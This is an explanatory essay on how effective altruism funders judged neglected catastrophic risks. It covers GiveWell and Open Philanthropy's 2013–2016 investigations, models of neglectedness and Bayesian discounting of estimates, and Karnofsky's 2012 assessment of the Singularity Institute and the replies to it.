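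In papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman modelled communication among scientists instead of their temperament. The scientists in his model choose between an established option and a new one, such as two treatments for a disease. Each uses the option that currently looks better, sees how it performs, and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. A new treatment that is slightly better may still do badly by chance in its first few trials. If every scientist sees those results, the whole community may drop the treatment at once, and since nobody then uses it, nobody finds out that it was better. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the results spread slowly, and someone is likely to keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it is better. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better option more often, though they took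 longer.

Strong prior opinions had a similar effect in his model, because stubborn scientists keep pursuing a losing idea for a while. But stubbornness and poor communication together were harmful, because the community then stayed divided for too long.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limited communication helped only in a small range of settings, where the problem was hard to learn about because the community was small, each round of research produced little data, and the two options were nearly equal in merit. In other settings, full communication was about as reliable and faster.

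Existential-risk research meets the first two conditions better than most sciences do, because its groups are few and its evidence is thin. It is therefore one of the fields where early agreement could do lasting damage. Zollman's model fits the field badly in another respect, because his scientists get a result every time they try something, while nobody can run a trial of a policy against extinction and see whether it worked. If a group in this field abandons a good idea, only another group that never shared its reasons for doing so is likely to revive it. Because the field has one main funder and a few linked institutes, someone may have to fund that second group deliberately.

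## GiveWell's search for neglected risks, 2013–2014

GiveWell became known for recommending charities with strong evidence behind them, such as the bed-net distributor that 80,000 Hours used as a benchmark. In 2013 and 2014, a small team there looked for large risks that other donors had overlooked. The team, first called GiveWell Labs and then the Open Philanthropy Project, later became independent as Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. It used the term "global catastrophic risk" for risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, so most of what it studied was existential risk or close to it.

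Besides counting other funders, the team had to decide whether those who stayed away had missed an opportunity or turned it down.

### Who was spending what

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) covers groups that work on such risks in general. It is a "shallow investigation", the team's name for a brief look that helps it decide what to study next. It lists seven groups with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, with about $1.1 million each.

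Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014) brought together what the team had learned about individual risks. Most of the figures below are his, but the nuclear figure comes from GiveWell's *Nuclear security* and the asteroid figure from a 2013 GiveWell post. Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it.

| Area | Annual spending that the team found |
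|---|---|
| Groups working on catastrophic risks in general | a few million dollars |
| Solar geoengineering research | about $10 million worldwide, mostly from governments |
| Nuclear security | about $31 million from philanthropy |
| Asteroid detection | tens of millions of dollars |
| Climate change | hundreds of millions of dollars from US philanthropy |
| Biosecurity | about $5 billion from the US government, little from foundations |

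Berger knew of no catastrophic risk, apart from nuclear security and climate change, that received more than single-digit millions of dollars from philanthropists. Such counts tend to grow when someone repeats them. GiveWell's later *Nuclear weapons policy* reports about the same sum from foundations, but adds the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that spends $17–18 million a year and gets most of its money from other sources.

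Whether biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous research, is neglected depends on whose money one counts. If foundations gave, say, $5 million a year, the US government was spending a thousand times as much, a difference of six points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. Berger counted the two separately because governments and foundations have different incentives, and because a small grant might influence how a government spends a much larger sum. This argument is reasonable, but it is more about leverage than neglect. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority, partly because it saw many ways to improve preparedness that government spending had not addressed.

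The search also lowered the team's opinion of some causes. Berger reasoned that if humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction from natural causes every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years (0.9^30). He noted that such reasoning is suspect, because only a species that survived can look back on its record, but natural risks also seemed less promising as causes when considered individually. Antibiotic resistance seemed unlikely to threaten civilisation, since people had managed without antibiotics until about 1940. Large volcanic eruptions might be a bigger worry than asteroids, but nobody could prevent them. Berger's leading candidates all concerned risks that were at least partly human-made: biosecurity, research on solar geoengineering and its governance, and, with less confidence, artificial intelligence.

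Few people did this work, and they got much of their information from a few people inside the small field they were assessing. Open Philanthropy described its look at the general groups as "rather cursory". It consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and both institutes were among the seven groups. According to a 2014 staffing update from Open Philanthropy, one employee did the deeper work on biosecurity and geoengineering and several briefer investigations, and a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute did others on contract. Berger wrote that most people who compared these risks with one another had links to effective altruism, as his own team did.

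### Broad market efficiency

In an efficient financial market, traders spot bargains so quickly that an outsider can rarely beat them. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency*, a May 2013 post by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, applies this idea to doing good. People do useful work for recognition, out of pride, or because they want to help, and foundation staff told GiveWell that they look for neglected areas. If enough people act on such motives, someone will usually have taken the easiest opportunities, even though nobody has surveyed them all. Karnofsky treats efficiency as a matter of degree, and a donor needs more talent and effort to beat a more efficient market.

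When GiveWell began, he expected philanthropy to be very inefficient, because donors seemed to follow good stories instead of good ideas. If so, money should have been short for "wonky" causes, which had strong analysis behind them but no moving story, and for "wacky" ones, which struck conventional people as far-fetched. His experience did not support this very well. In 2012 GiveWell could identify no major foundation working on meta-research, which studies how to make research more reliable. When it looked more closely, it found several, as well as funders who supported such projects under the name of their own field. Tens of millions of dollars were going into detecting asteroids, even though the cause sounded far-fetched. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had closed its biosecurity programme after US spending on biodefence, strictly defined, rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion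 in 2010.

Karnofsky concluded that a cause that sounds odd isn't necessarily neglected, because one or two unusual donors can turn an underfunded cause into an overfunded one. A few donors mattered a great deal in nuclear security, where five foundations supplied about $27 million of the $31 million in funding, and the MacArthur Foundation, which supplied $8.5 million, later withdrew. Karnofsky saw "no substitute for doing the legwork" of finding out who is active in a cause. He still believed that some causes were far more underfunded than others, and that hardly anyone in philanthropy chose causes strategically.

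Brian Tomasik replied in the comments that he was not surprised every promising cause had someone working on it, since almost every topic does. He thought the important question was whether each cause had enough people. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had found major funders in each cause it had examined, even though no systematic review existed that could have guided them there. He reasoned that something else must be leading people to promising but ignored causes, and that it might also lead them to causes that were merely short of money.

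His sample probably exaggerates that force. GiveWell mostly examined causes that someone had suggested to it or that were already under discussion, so the sample was unlikely to include causes nobody had thought of. By June 2014 the team had also found several risks with almost no philanthropic money, which is consistent with funders noticing most causes but funding them very unevenly.

Karnofsky also thought bargains were scarce because GiveWell had struggled to find detailed, compelling proposals that lacked a funder. He suspected that people write proposals only after a funder shows interest, and later events support him. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that works on existential risks, offered grants for AI safety research with $10 million from Elon Musk. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation from that year,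 reports about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that, more recently, a consortium of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, out of more than $68 million in proposals it considered promising. Longview is asking for donations, so its view of what is promising may be generous, but a field can clearly seem to lack projects until someone offers to fund them.

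### When a small budget is bad news

A simple model, proposed within the effective altruism movement, shows how much a donor should infer from other people's spending. Suppose the good done in a cause is

> (P + u) × ln(r)

where r is what everyone else spends on it, P is how promising it looks to the donor, and u is any further promise, positive or negative, that the donor cannot see. Because returns are logarithmic, the next unit of money achieves (P + u) ÷ r.

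Two causes look equally promising to a donor, with P = 10, but one receives 10 units of funding and the other 100. If the donor has missed nothing, the next unit does ten times as much good in the less-funded cause. But other funders may have looked more closely and found a hidden flaw in that cause (u = −5) and a hidden strength in the better-funded one (u = +5), which would partly explain how they spent their money.

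| Hidden promise (smaller, larger) | Next unit in the smaller cause | Next unit in the larger cause | Advantage of the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 | 10 times |
| −5, +5 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 | 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15 | 3.3 times |
| −8.2, +8.2 | 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18 | 18.2 ÷ 100 = 0.18 | none |

The smaller cause loses its advantage if the larger one is ten times as promising, the same ratio as their spending. Informed funders who shared the donor's values would produce this result, because they would keep moving money to whichever cause did more good with the next dollar until the two were equal. The donor could then infer from a cause's small budget only that it deserved little money.

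Nobody thinks philanthropy works as well as the last row assumes, and the argument from neglect holds even if there is a good chance that it does. If the other funders are equally likely to be perfectly informed or to have chosen at random, the next unit does, averaged over both possibilities, about 4.2 times as much good in the smaller cause. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are perfectly informed, it does 1.5 times as much.

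The argument is more fragile if returns diminish more slowly. With the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's returns (η = 0.375), the smaller cause starts with an advantage of only 2.4 times. Hidden promise of −5 and +5 is then enough to make the larger cause about a quarter better.

### Reasons for neglect that have nothing to do with value

A small budget is evidence against a cause only if it reflects what other funders know about the cause's promise. Suppose a cause this promising would normally attract 100 units of funding, but most funders care only a tenth as much about the outcome as the donor does. The donor would then expect the cause to get 10 units, so a budget of 10 is no reason to suspect a hidden flaw. If the difference in values would only reduce expected funding to 30, a budget of 10 leaves a threefold shortfall unexplained, and some of that may be because other funders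 know of a flaw.

Berger and Open Philanthropy offered several such explanations for catastrophic risks. One is that everyone shares the benefit of prevention, so no particular group gains enough to lobby for it. This is a good reason to expect too little spending on global risks as a class, but it is much less useful for choosing among them. Everyone also shares the benefit of a stable climate, and philanthropists spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so shared benefits cannot explain why geoengineering research gets so much less.

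Another explanation is that future people have no vote, but this explains the behaviour of governments better than that of foundations, which do not answer to voters. Berger cited the political theorist Rob Reich, a GiveWell board member, for the view that foundations are unusually well suited to long time horizons, and thought this made it more notable that they gave so little to these risks. The low funding could indicate an exceptional opportunity, or it could mean that the funders with the most freedom to care about the future had considered these risks and were not persuaded.

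Foundations may care less about future people than the donor does. Tomasik pointed out that the market should look less efficient to anyone with unusual values, such as someone who cares about insects nearly as much as about large animals. Karnofsky agreed that such a donor need not suspect that others know something about the work, but thought the donor should have a milder doubt about the values themselves. People find out what they value by introspection, which is not perfectly reliable, so he took wide disagreement as some evidence of a mistake. Tomasik replied that the strength of this evidence depends on how far other people are trying to answer the same question. If values are largely a matter of personal make-up, their disagreement means little.

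A third explanation is that nobody has experienced the event, whereas people prepare for floods because they remember them. Fear can also fade when a danger stays out of sight. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-security grantmaker, described a mistaken belief that nuclear weapons have posed no significant threat since the Cold War, according to Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a conversation with him. But inexperience also makes the work harder, and Berger expected catastrophic risks to do badly on tractability for this reason. Humanity might have to get its response right the first time, and a philanthropist would struggle to know whether a grant had made any difference. A donor who thinks inexperience explains why a risk gets little funding should therefore also lower their estimate of what the money can do.

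Parfit's thought experiment about nuclear war suggests that people are also insensitive to scale. Most people treat the death of the last 1 per cent of humanity as a smaller loss than the death of the first 99 per cent. If they are wrong, they will underfund measures that mainly prevent that last loss, such as shelters or plans for rebuilding after a collapse. They have no comparable reason to neglect the prevention of nuclear war or pandemics, because the prospect of losing the first 99 per cent already frightens them. Shulman told the team that researchers often estimate the risk of an asteroid impact but rarely the risk that the impact would cause extinction, as one would expect if people are insensitive to scale.

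These explanations restore much of the argument for work that targets extinction itself. They restore less of the argument for work that would also protect people alive today, since governments and ordinary donors already have reasons to fund it. A donor considering a particular risk still needs to know whether anyone competent has examined it and decided against acting on it.

### Set-up costs and increasing returns

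*A cause can be too neglected*, by a writer who had considered working on the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, explains why the best cause isn't necessarily one that nobody has worked on. The logarithmic formula implies that it is, because the value of the next unit of spending grows without limit as spending approaches zero. The post points out that in an untouched field nobody has built up knowledge, every employee is a beginner with no mentor, and fundraisers have to explain a problem that donors have never heard of. A suicide hotline doesn't have these difficulties, because many people already know how to run one.

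One commenter suggested measuring neglectedness for the sum a donor intends to spend, because a cause where the first dollar achieves nothing may still be an excellent use of a larger sum. Suppose that a new cause needs $3 million before it achieves anything. A donor who spreads $12 million evenly over four such causes achieves nothing, while putting it all into one leaves $9 million for useful work.

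The author considers this a minor argument that the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh. Starting work on a cause also takes fewer resources when people in a neighbouring field already have useful skills. Animal advocates know how to lobby legislators, which might help baitfish. But their campaigns against companies depend on customers who care about animals, and bait sellers probably have few such customers. Open Philanthropy faced a similar problem with geoengineering in 2015. So few people worked on it that a specialist hired to make grants might first have to create interest among researchers who were not looking for money, and the team was unsure whether that would be wise or efficient.

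Returns can also increase after the start. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, describes problems where partial progress achieves almost nothing, such as developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease. If the last step requires all the earlier ones, the essay argues, every unit of work contributes equally, regardless of how many came before. Similarly, a campaign to pass a law has achieved little if it wins 49 per cent of the votes, and the next few votes are worth more than all the others.

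This objection is strongest when people know roughly how much a solution will cost, which they usually do not. Suppose the cost is somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the true figure. A field that has spent $1 million has about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding the solution with its next million. A field that has spent $100 million without success has about a 0.2 per cent chance, some 35 times lower. So even an all-or-nothing problem can have diminishing returns in expectation when nobody knows how much work it needs.

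The essay makes two points that this calculation does not answer. First, early research may be needed to find good opportunities, so a field that has been studied more can offer better ones, as global health does thanks to cost-effectiveness studies. Second, returns diminish more slowly in a large problem than in a small one, because a large problem contains more easy tasks. For example, there is far more to do in building a robust system of global governance than in eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. The essay advises treating neglect as weak evidence that even a brief investigation should outweigh, and GiveWell had come to much the same view in practice.

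### Work that other people will do later

Estimates of neglect usually count this year's spending, while estimates of importance often cover a century or more. This makes long-term problems look more neglected than they are. Spending of $10 million a year on a risk adds up to $1 billion over a century if it stays level, and about $26 billion if it grows by 5 per cent a year. Future generations will presumably also want to survive, and will spend some of their own money on reducing the risk.

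How much this reduces the value of acting now depends on when the danger comes. Suppose the risk is the same every year and a donor could pay for a system that halves it. If somebody else would build the same system in thirty years anyway, the donor's contribution is the protection during those thirty years, or 30 per cent of the benefit calculated over the whole century. That may still be a lot. People in 2060 can do nothing about a nuclear war in 2030, so for a danger that already exists, it is fair to compare this year's risk with this year's spending.

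The objection is stronger when the danger is still decades away. In its 2015 investigation, Coefficient Giving accepted that others might do the most important work on AI once the risks were closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant or less efficient. But it noted that many researchers in a survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would match a typical human in most professions within ten years. It also thought that a research field takes a long time to mature, so the people needed later would have to start early.

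### "Justified confidence"

The team disagreed about why others were not working on risks from artificial intelligence, the cause where knowing the reason mattered most. Most academic AI researchers seemed not to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. Berger was inclined to defer to them, although he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that supported their view. He thought funding one could be valuable, even if it showed that they were right. In a note added to Berger's June 2014 post, Karnofsky asked whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act despite a reasonable chance that it would help, and he guessed the latter.

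To find out, the team looked for people who had that confidence and could defend it. It approached senior computer scientists and read critics' replies to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), then the most detailed argument for the risk. In 2015 two people represented the team at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and Musk's $10 million followed. Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update". It added $1,186,000 to the grants programme, according to Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

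One step in Coefficient Giving's 2015 investigation was questionable. Coefficient Giving did not know whether the people who signed the letter meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, it took their support as a reason to worry more. If they did not, it inferred that they had not engaged with the question, and it worried more because people in a good position to examine the risk were not doing so. Since both readings raised the estimate, the inquiry was a fair test only if some other finding could lower it. Finding researchers who had thought hard about the problem and had good reasons to dismiss it could have done so. The team searched for such researchers but found the published objections largely unconvincing, because many were about conscious machines with bad emotions, whereas the serious worry was a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

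In early 2016 the team asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, making a special effort to reach sceptics. It had held 25 conversations when Karnofsky reported the results in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most people seemed generally supportive of its plans. But a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. The more useful finding was that most interviewees had not spent significant time on the question.

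In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published that September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had first assumed the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern and were not bothering to explain them. He now believed that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise", because the risks mixed technical and social questions, had no obvious bearing on any near-term problem and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. In the model, other people's inactivity was weak evidence about u because few of them had tried to estimate it.

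This removed a reason for pessimism about the work but provided little evidence that it would succeed. Karnofsky said that tractability had long been his biggest reservation, and he worried that his team was in an "echo chamber" with its advisers and the effective altruism community. He had also become more willing to trust that community's judgment about causes, partly because it had noticed AI early, so his later opinions were less independent of it than his earlier ones. He still made AI a major priority for 2016. The team committed senior staff time more readily than money because few projects were ready for a grant. In biosecurity, by contrast, Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* forecast at least $10 million in grants.

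## GiveWell and the Singularity Institute: judging work with little evidence

Two years before Berger compared catastrophic risks, GiveWell assessed one of the organisations working on them, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Founded in 2000, the institute aimed to ensure that machines more intelligent than people would have goals compatible with human values. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute spent several years mostly explaining the problem to intellectuals and the public. In 2013 it became MIRI and turned to technical research.

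After repeated requests for GiveWell to evaluate the institute, Karnofsky published his assessment in 2012. Many supporters had told him that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make it the best charity. His assessment relies on his explanation, published the year before, of why he rejected such arguments.

### Pulling weak estimates towards the prior

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by Karnofsky, argues against ranking charities by their estimated value alone. An estimate can be a poor guide even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. Its formula treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the average. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only 3.97,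 while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

Charities have no equivalent number of reviews, so Karnofsky proposed a version based on the likely size of the error. The donor starts with a prior, which is what they would expect of a project before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation e. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the result for GiveWell:

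> adjusted estimate = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

The result is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, with less weight on the less certain one. Take a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 100. If the estimate's error is 50, the adjusted figure is about 1.04, so the donor should almost ignore the estimate. If the error is 5, the adjusted figure is about 4.8.

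Karnofsky used the same formula to answer "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claim of size X with an error of the same size is worth X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so a bigger unsupported threat deserves less attention. Some people multiply an extravagant estimate by 10 or 1 per cent to be cautious. He thought the result was usually still far too high, because they had no reason to think the discount was the right size.

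He did not expect donors to calculate the adjustment often. Nobody knows how much good the average charity does, or whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all altruistic efforts. He relied instead on rules of thumb, such as giving more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of reasoning. His own prior was sceptical because GiveWell usually found more unwarranted optimism the more closely it examined an estimate. By the time GiveWell published *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, it had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid.

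### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among many projects creates a further problem, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. In one of the paper's examples, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero. With ten such options the highest estimate would average about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5.

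The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after learning of an error in the simulation.

When a donor picks the option with the highest estimate, poorly studied options are the most likely to be overestimated. Suppose ten causes are equally good, but the estimates for five of them have an error of 1 and the other five have an error of 10. One of the poorly studied causes will have the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time, and the highest estimate will be too high by nearly 12 on average. A donor who compares bed nets, which have been tested in randomised trials, with a handful of speculative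 projects should expect a similar bias.

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) recommends adjusting each estimate towards a prior before ranking them, a Bayesian remedy much like Karnofsky's. The Singularity Institute hired Muehlhauser the same month, and he was its executive director when Karnofsky assessed it. Avoiding numbers doesn't protect donors from the optimizer's curse because, as Coverage Critic (2019) points out, a donor who informally compares impressions of several funding opportunities is also uncertain, possibly biased and looking for the best one.

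### How large the discount should be

Much of the severity of Karnofsky's formula comes from the prior. If projects have a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a project worth 100 is 99 standard deviations above average, so the donor has in effect assumed that no such project exists.

In the comments on the 2011 post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but questioned this choice of distribution. He argued that the right prior for Pascal's Mugging was neither normal nor log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). He considered the log-normal curve only a useful approximation even for health programmes in poor countries, because some programmes do harm and others save as much money as they cost.

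A prior with heavy tails, in which extreme values are rare but possible, discounts well-supported high estimates much less and weak ones somewhat less. As a crude example, suppose one project in a hundred is worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is still 1. An estimate of 100 with an error of 5 now stays at practically 100 instead of falling to 4.8, because a worthless project would almost never get such a high estimate. With an error of 50, it falls to about 7, compared with 1.04 under the normal prior.

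Another commenter, David Barry, showed that the spread of the prior matters for ordinary charities too. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis and assumed it belonged in the top 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of these charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, the figure would be about $4,500. Barry thought the size of this spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which was recommending such charities.

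The formula also treats the value of a donation as a single number, but for existential risk that value is the product of how much is at stake and how far the donation lowers the risk. Anyone can check that more than 8 billion people are alive, whereas in Pascal's Mugging the number of victims rests on the stranger's word. Suppose a charity claims that a grant would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation. A sceptical donor would have guessed one in a billion. If the donor gives the two figures equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the estimated reduction is about one in 30 million, and the grant saves about 250 lives in expectation. The donor has heavily discounted the doubtful effect but not the number of people alive. Separating the two helps less once future generations are included, because nobody can count them.

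Neglect affects the formula in two opposite ways, which correspond to steps 3 and 4 of the argument. If a small field holds easy gains, its projects probably vary more in value than those in a crowded field, so the prior should be wider. Widening it from 1 to 10 has the same effect as reducing the estimate's error from 50 to 5, and the estimate of 100 again becomes 4.8. But a lack of research also increases the error. If the prior's width and the error both grow tenfold, the discount does not change. A donor has to judge which effect is stronger in a given field.

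### What Karnofsky examined and what he objected to

Karnofsky had known the institute's supporters since 2007. In a post about its annual Singularity Summit, GiveWell (2010) reported his view that the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In 2011 he interviewed its staff and had a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported it. He also read a very large share of its published arguments and talked to supporters and to outsiders who understood the subject. Muehlhauser reviewed a draft of the assessment. Few small charities get so much outside scrutiny, though Karnofsky did nearly all of it. Other GiveWell staff agreed with the conclusion, but he asked readers to attribute the specific arguments only to him.

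The institute believed that someone might soon build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It thought such a machine would pursue its goals so effectively that nobody could stop it, so it wanted a theory of "Friendliness" that would make those goals compatible with what people want. Karnofsky doubted that the theory would make the machine safe. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for a machine's Friendliness before anyone switched it on, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them along the way. He quoted a comment comparing the problem to cryptography, where researchers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

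Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and then carry it out. He believed that a highly intelligent tool would be extremely useful, would have no motive to deceive anyone, and could help researchers test ideas for a safe agent. He thought the institute was preparing to build agents, and that this was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it, if it had any effect.

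His remaining objection was that the scenario was too specific. Friendliness theory seemed to him to matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialised AI had changed the world so much that any earlier theory was obsolete. In the exchange with Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), he had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

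Neither of these 90 per cent figures had much more evidence behind it than the institute's forecasts did, and Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the first.

Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were easier to check. It had published little for its size, and staff spent much of their time on blog posts and training in rationality. In the interview published as Karnofsky (2011), staff described projects that included a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet. The institute's best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its specific views. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky also complained that staff believed they were more rational than other people but did not test that belief by, for example, aiming for achievements that would impress outsiders.

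He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, though he thought the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. He did not extend this verdict to the cause of reducing global catastrophic risks, which he called "relatively high-potential". He rejected the argument that a donor should support an organisation because it is the only one working on a neglected cause, since a better organisation may appear. Donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and grant it later.

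### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism, especially about the institute's past competence, and thought the rest was mistaken but had not yet been clearly answered in writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described problems he had solved by reading what experts recommended and following it. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Among other improvements, three or four people now regularly checked the institute's bank accounts.

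Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. It had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. This is a fair argument against cutting off all funding to a badly managed group, particularly when no other group exists, though commenters pointed out that many of the reforms had cost very little. More worryingly, one asked whether the institute, if it had ignored the basic literature on management, had also ignored the basics of AI when it disagreed with mainstream researchers.

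Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool rather than an agent does not make its mathematics much easier to get right. He accepted that there might be some difference in safety, but said a sufficiently advanced AI that went wrong would do so in mostly the same way under either name. A systems administrator in the same discussion described routinely turning tools into agents at work, by writing a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also held that comparing approaches such as tool AI was part of the research the institute wanted to do.

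### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By 2016 Karnofsky believed that MIRI had improved significantly as an organisation, which fits both his criticisms and Muehlhauser's promise to act on them. He had also become much less attached to the argument about tools. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer document behind his September 2016 post, explains that in 2012 he had guessed this argument was the experts' unstated reason for not supporting the institute. But when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researcher use the argument against the book.

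Karnofsky had also learned more about how researchers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and he came to think this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. The tool he had imagined would show its reasoning, but deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, makes it hard to see how a program arrives at an answer. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that they would be infeasible.

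He was also wrong about the role of tiny probabilities. Most of the supporters he met had relied on them, but key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally argued that their main scenarios had a probability of at least 1 per cent, or even 10 per cent. Such estimates can still be badly mistaken, but a donor can examine the reasons for them, which is not possible with a mugger's threat.

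Karnofsky's broadest change of mind was about feedback. He had believed that people achieve little unless they can try something, see what happens and adjust. But when his team looked at 100 claimed successes in philanthropy, many seemed to have worked roughly as planned with less feedback than he expected. He also read about research organisations such as Bell Labs and the US defence agency DARPA, which had produced great value through risky long-term projects with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used simple arguments to reach views on slavery and women's rights that later generations came to share. Karnofsky doubted that these cases could be fully explained as the survivors of many failed attempts. But he said he had looked for failures only occasionally, so the evidence justifies little more than a weaker belief in the need for feedback.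 He still thought that many people in effective altruism underrated feedback.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 without being convinced by its research. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), technical advisers thought MIRI's main agenda had limited potential compared with other research directions. They agreed that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI's research might improve and because MIRI had done early work explaining the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's.

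Over these four years, Karnofsky's estimate of the cause rose a great deal and his opinion of the management improved, while the funder's opinion of the research remained low. His assessment held up best on bookkeeping, management and output, all of which an outsider could check in 2012. He changed his mind most on the questions where neither he nor the institute had much evidence. That is what one would expect if confidence depends on evidence, but a donor who had treated the 2012 discount as final would have missed his upward revision of the cause.

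### Hurford's case against unproven causes

Peter Hurford, who later co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argued for a stricter standard in *Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* (2013). He agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but doubted anyone could do so reliably. Donors to speculative causes must rely on common sense and rough calculations, which he thought had a bad record and encouraged well-known biases. He decided to give to GiveWell's top charities, except when a donation would help him learn more about impact.

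Critics of this position reply that the recommended charities are also unproven if judged by their effects on the far future. A trial can show that bed nets prevent malaria deaths over a few years, but not how saving those lives will affect the world in 2200. Hurford had anticipated this objection and thought the clear near-term benefit was enough to justify the donation. His answer works for donors who value that benefit for its own sake, but even precise evidence about the next few years offers little guidance to someone who believes that nearly all the value lies in the far future.

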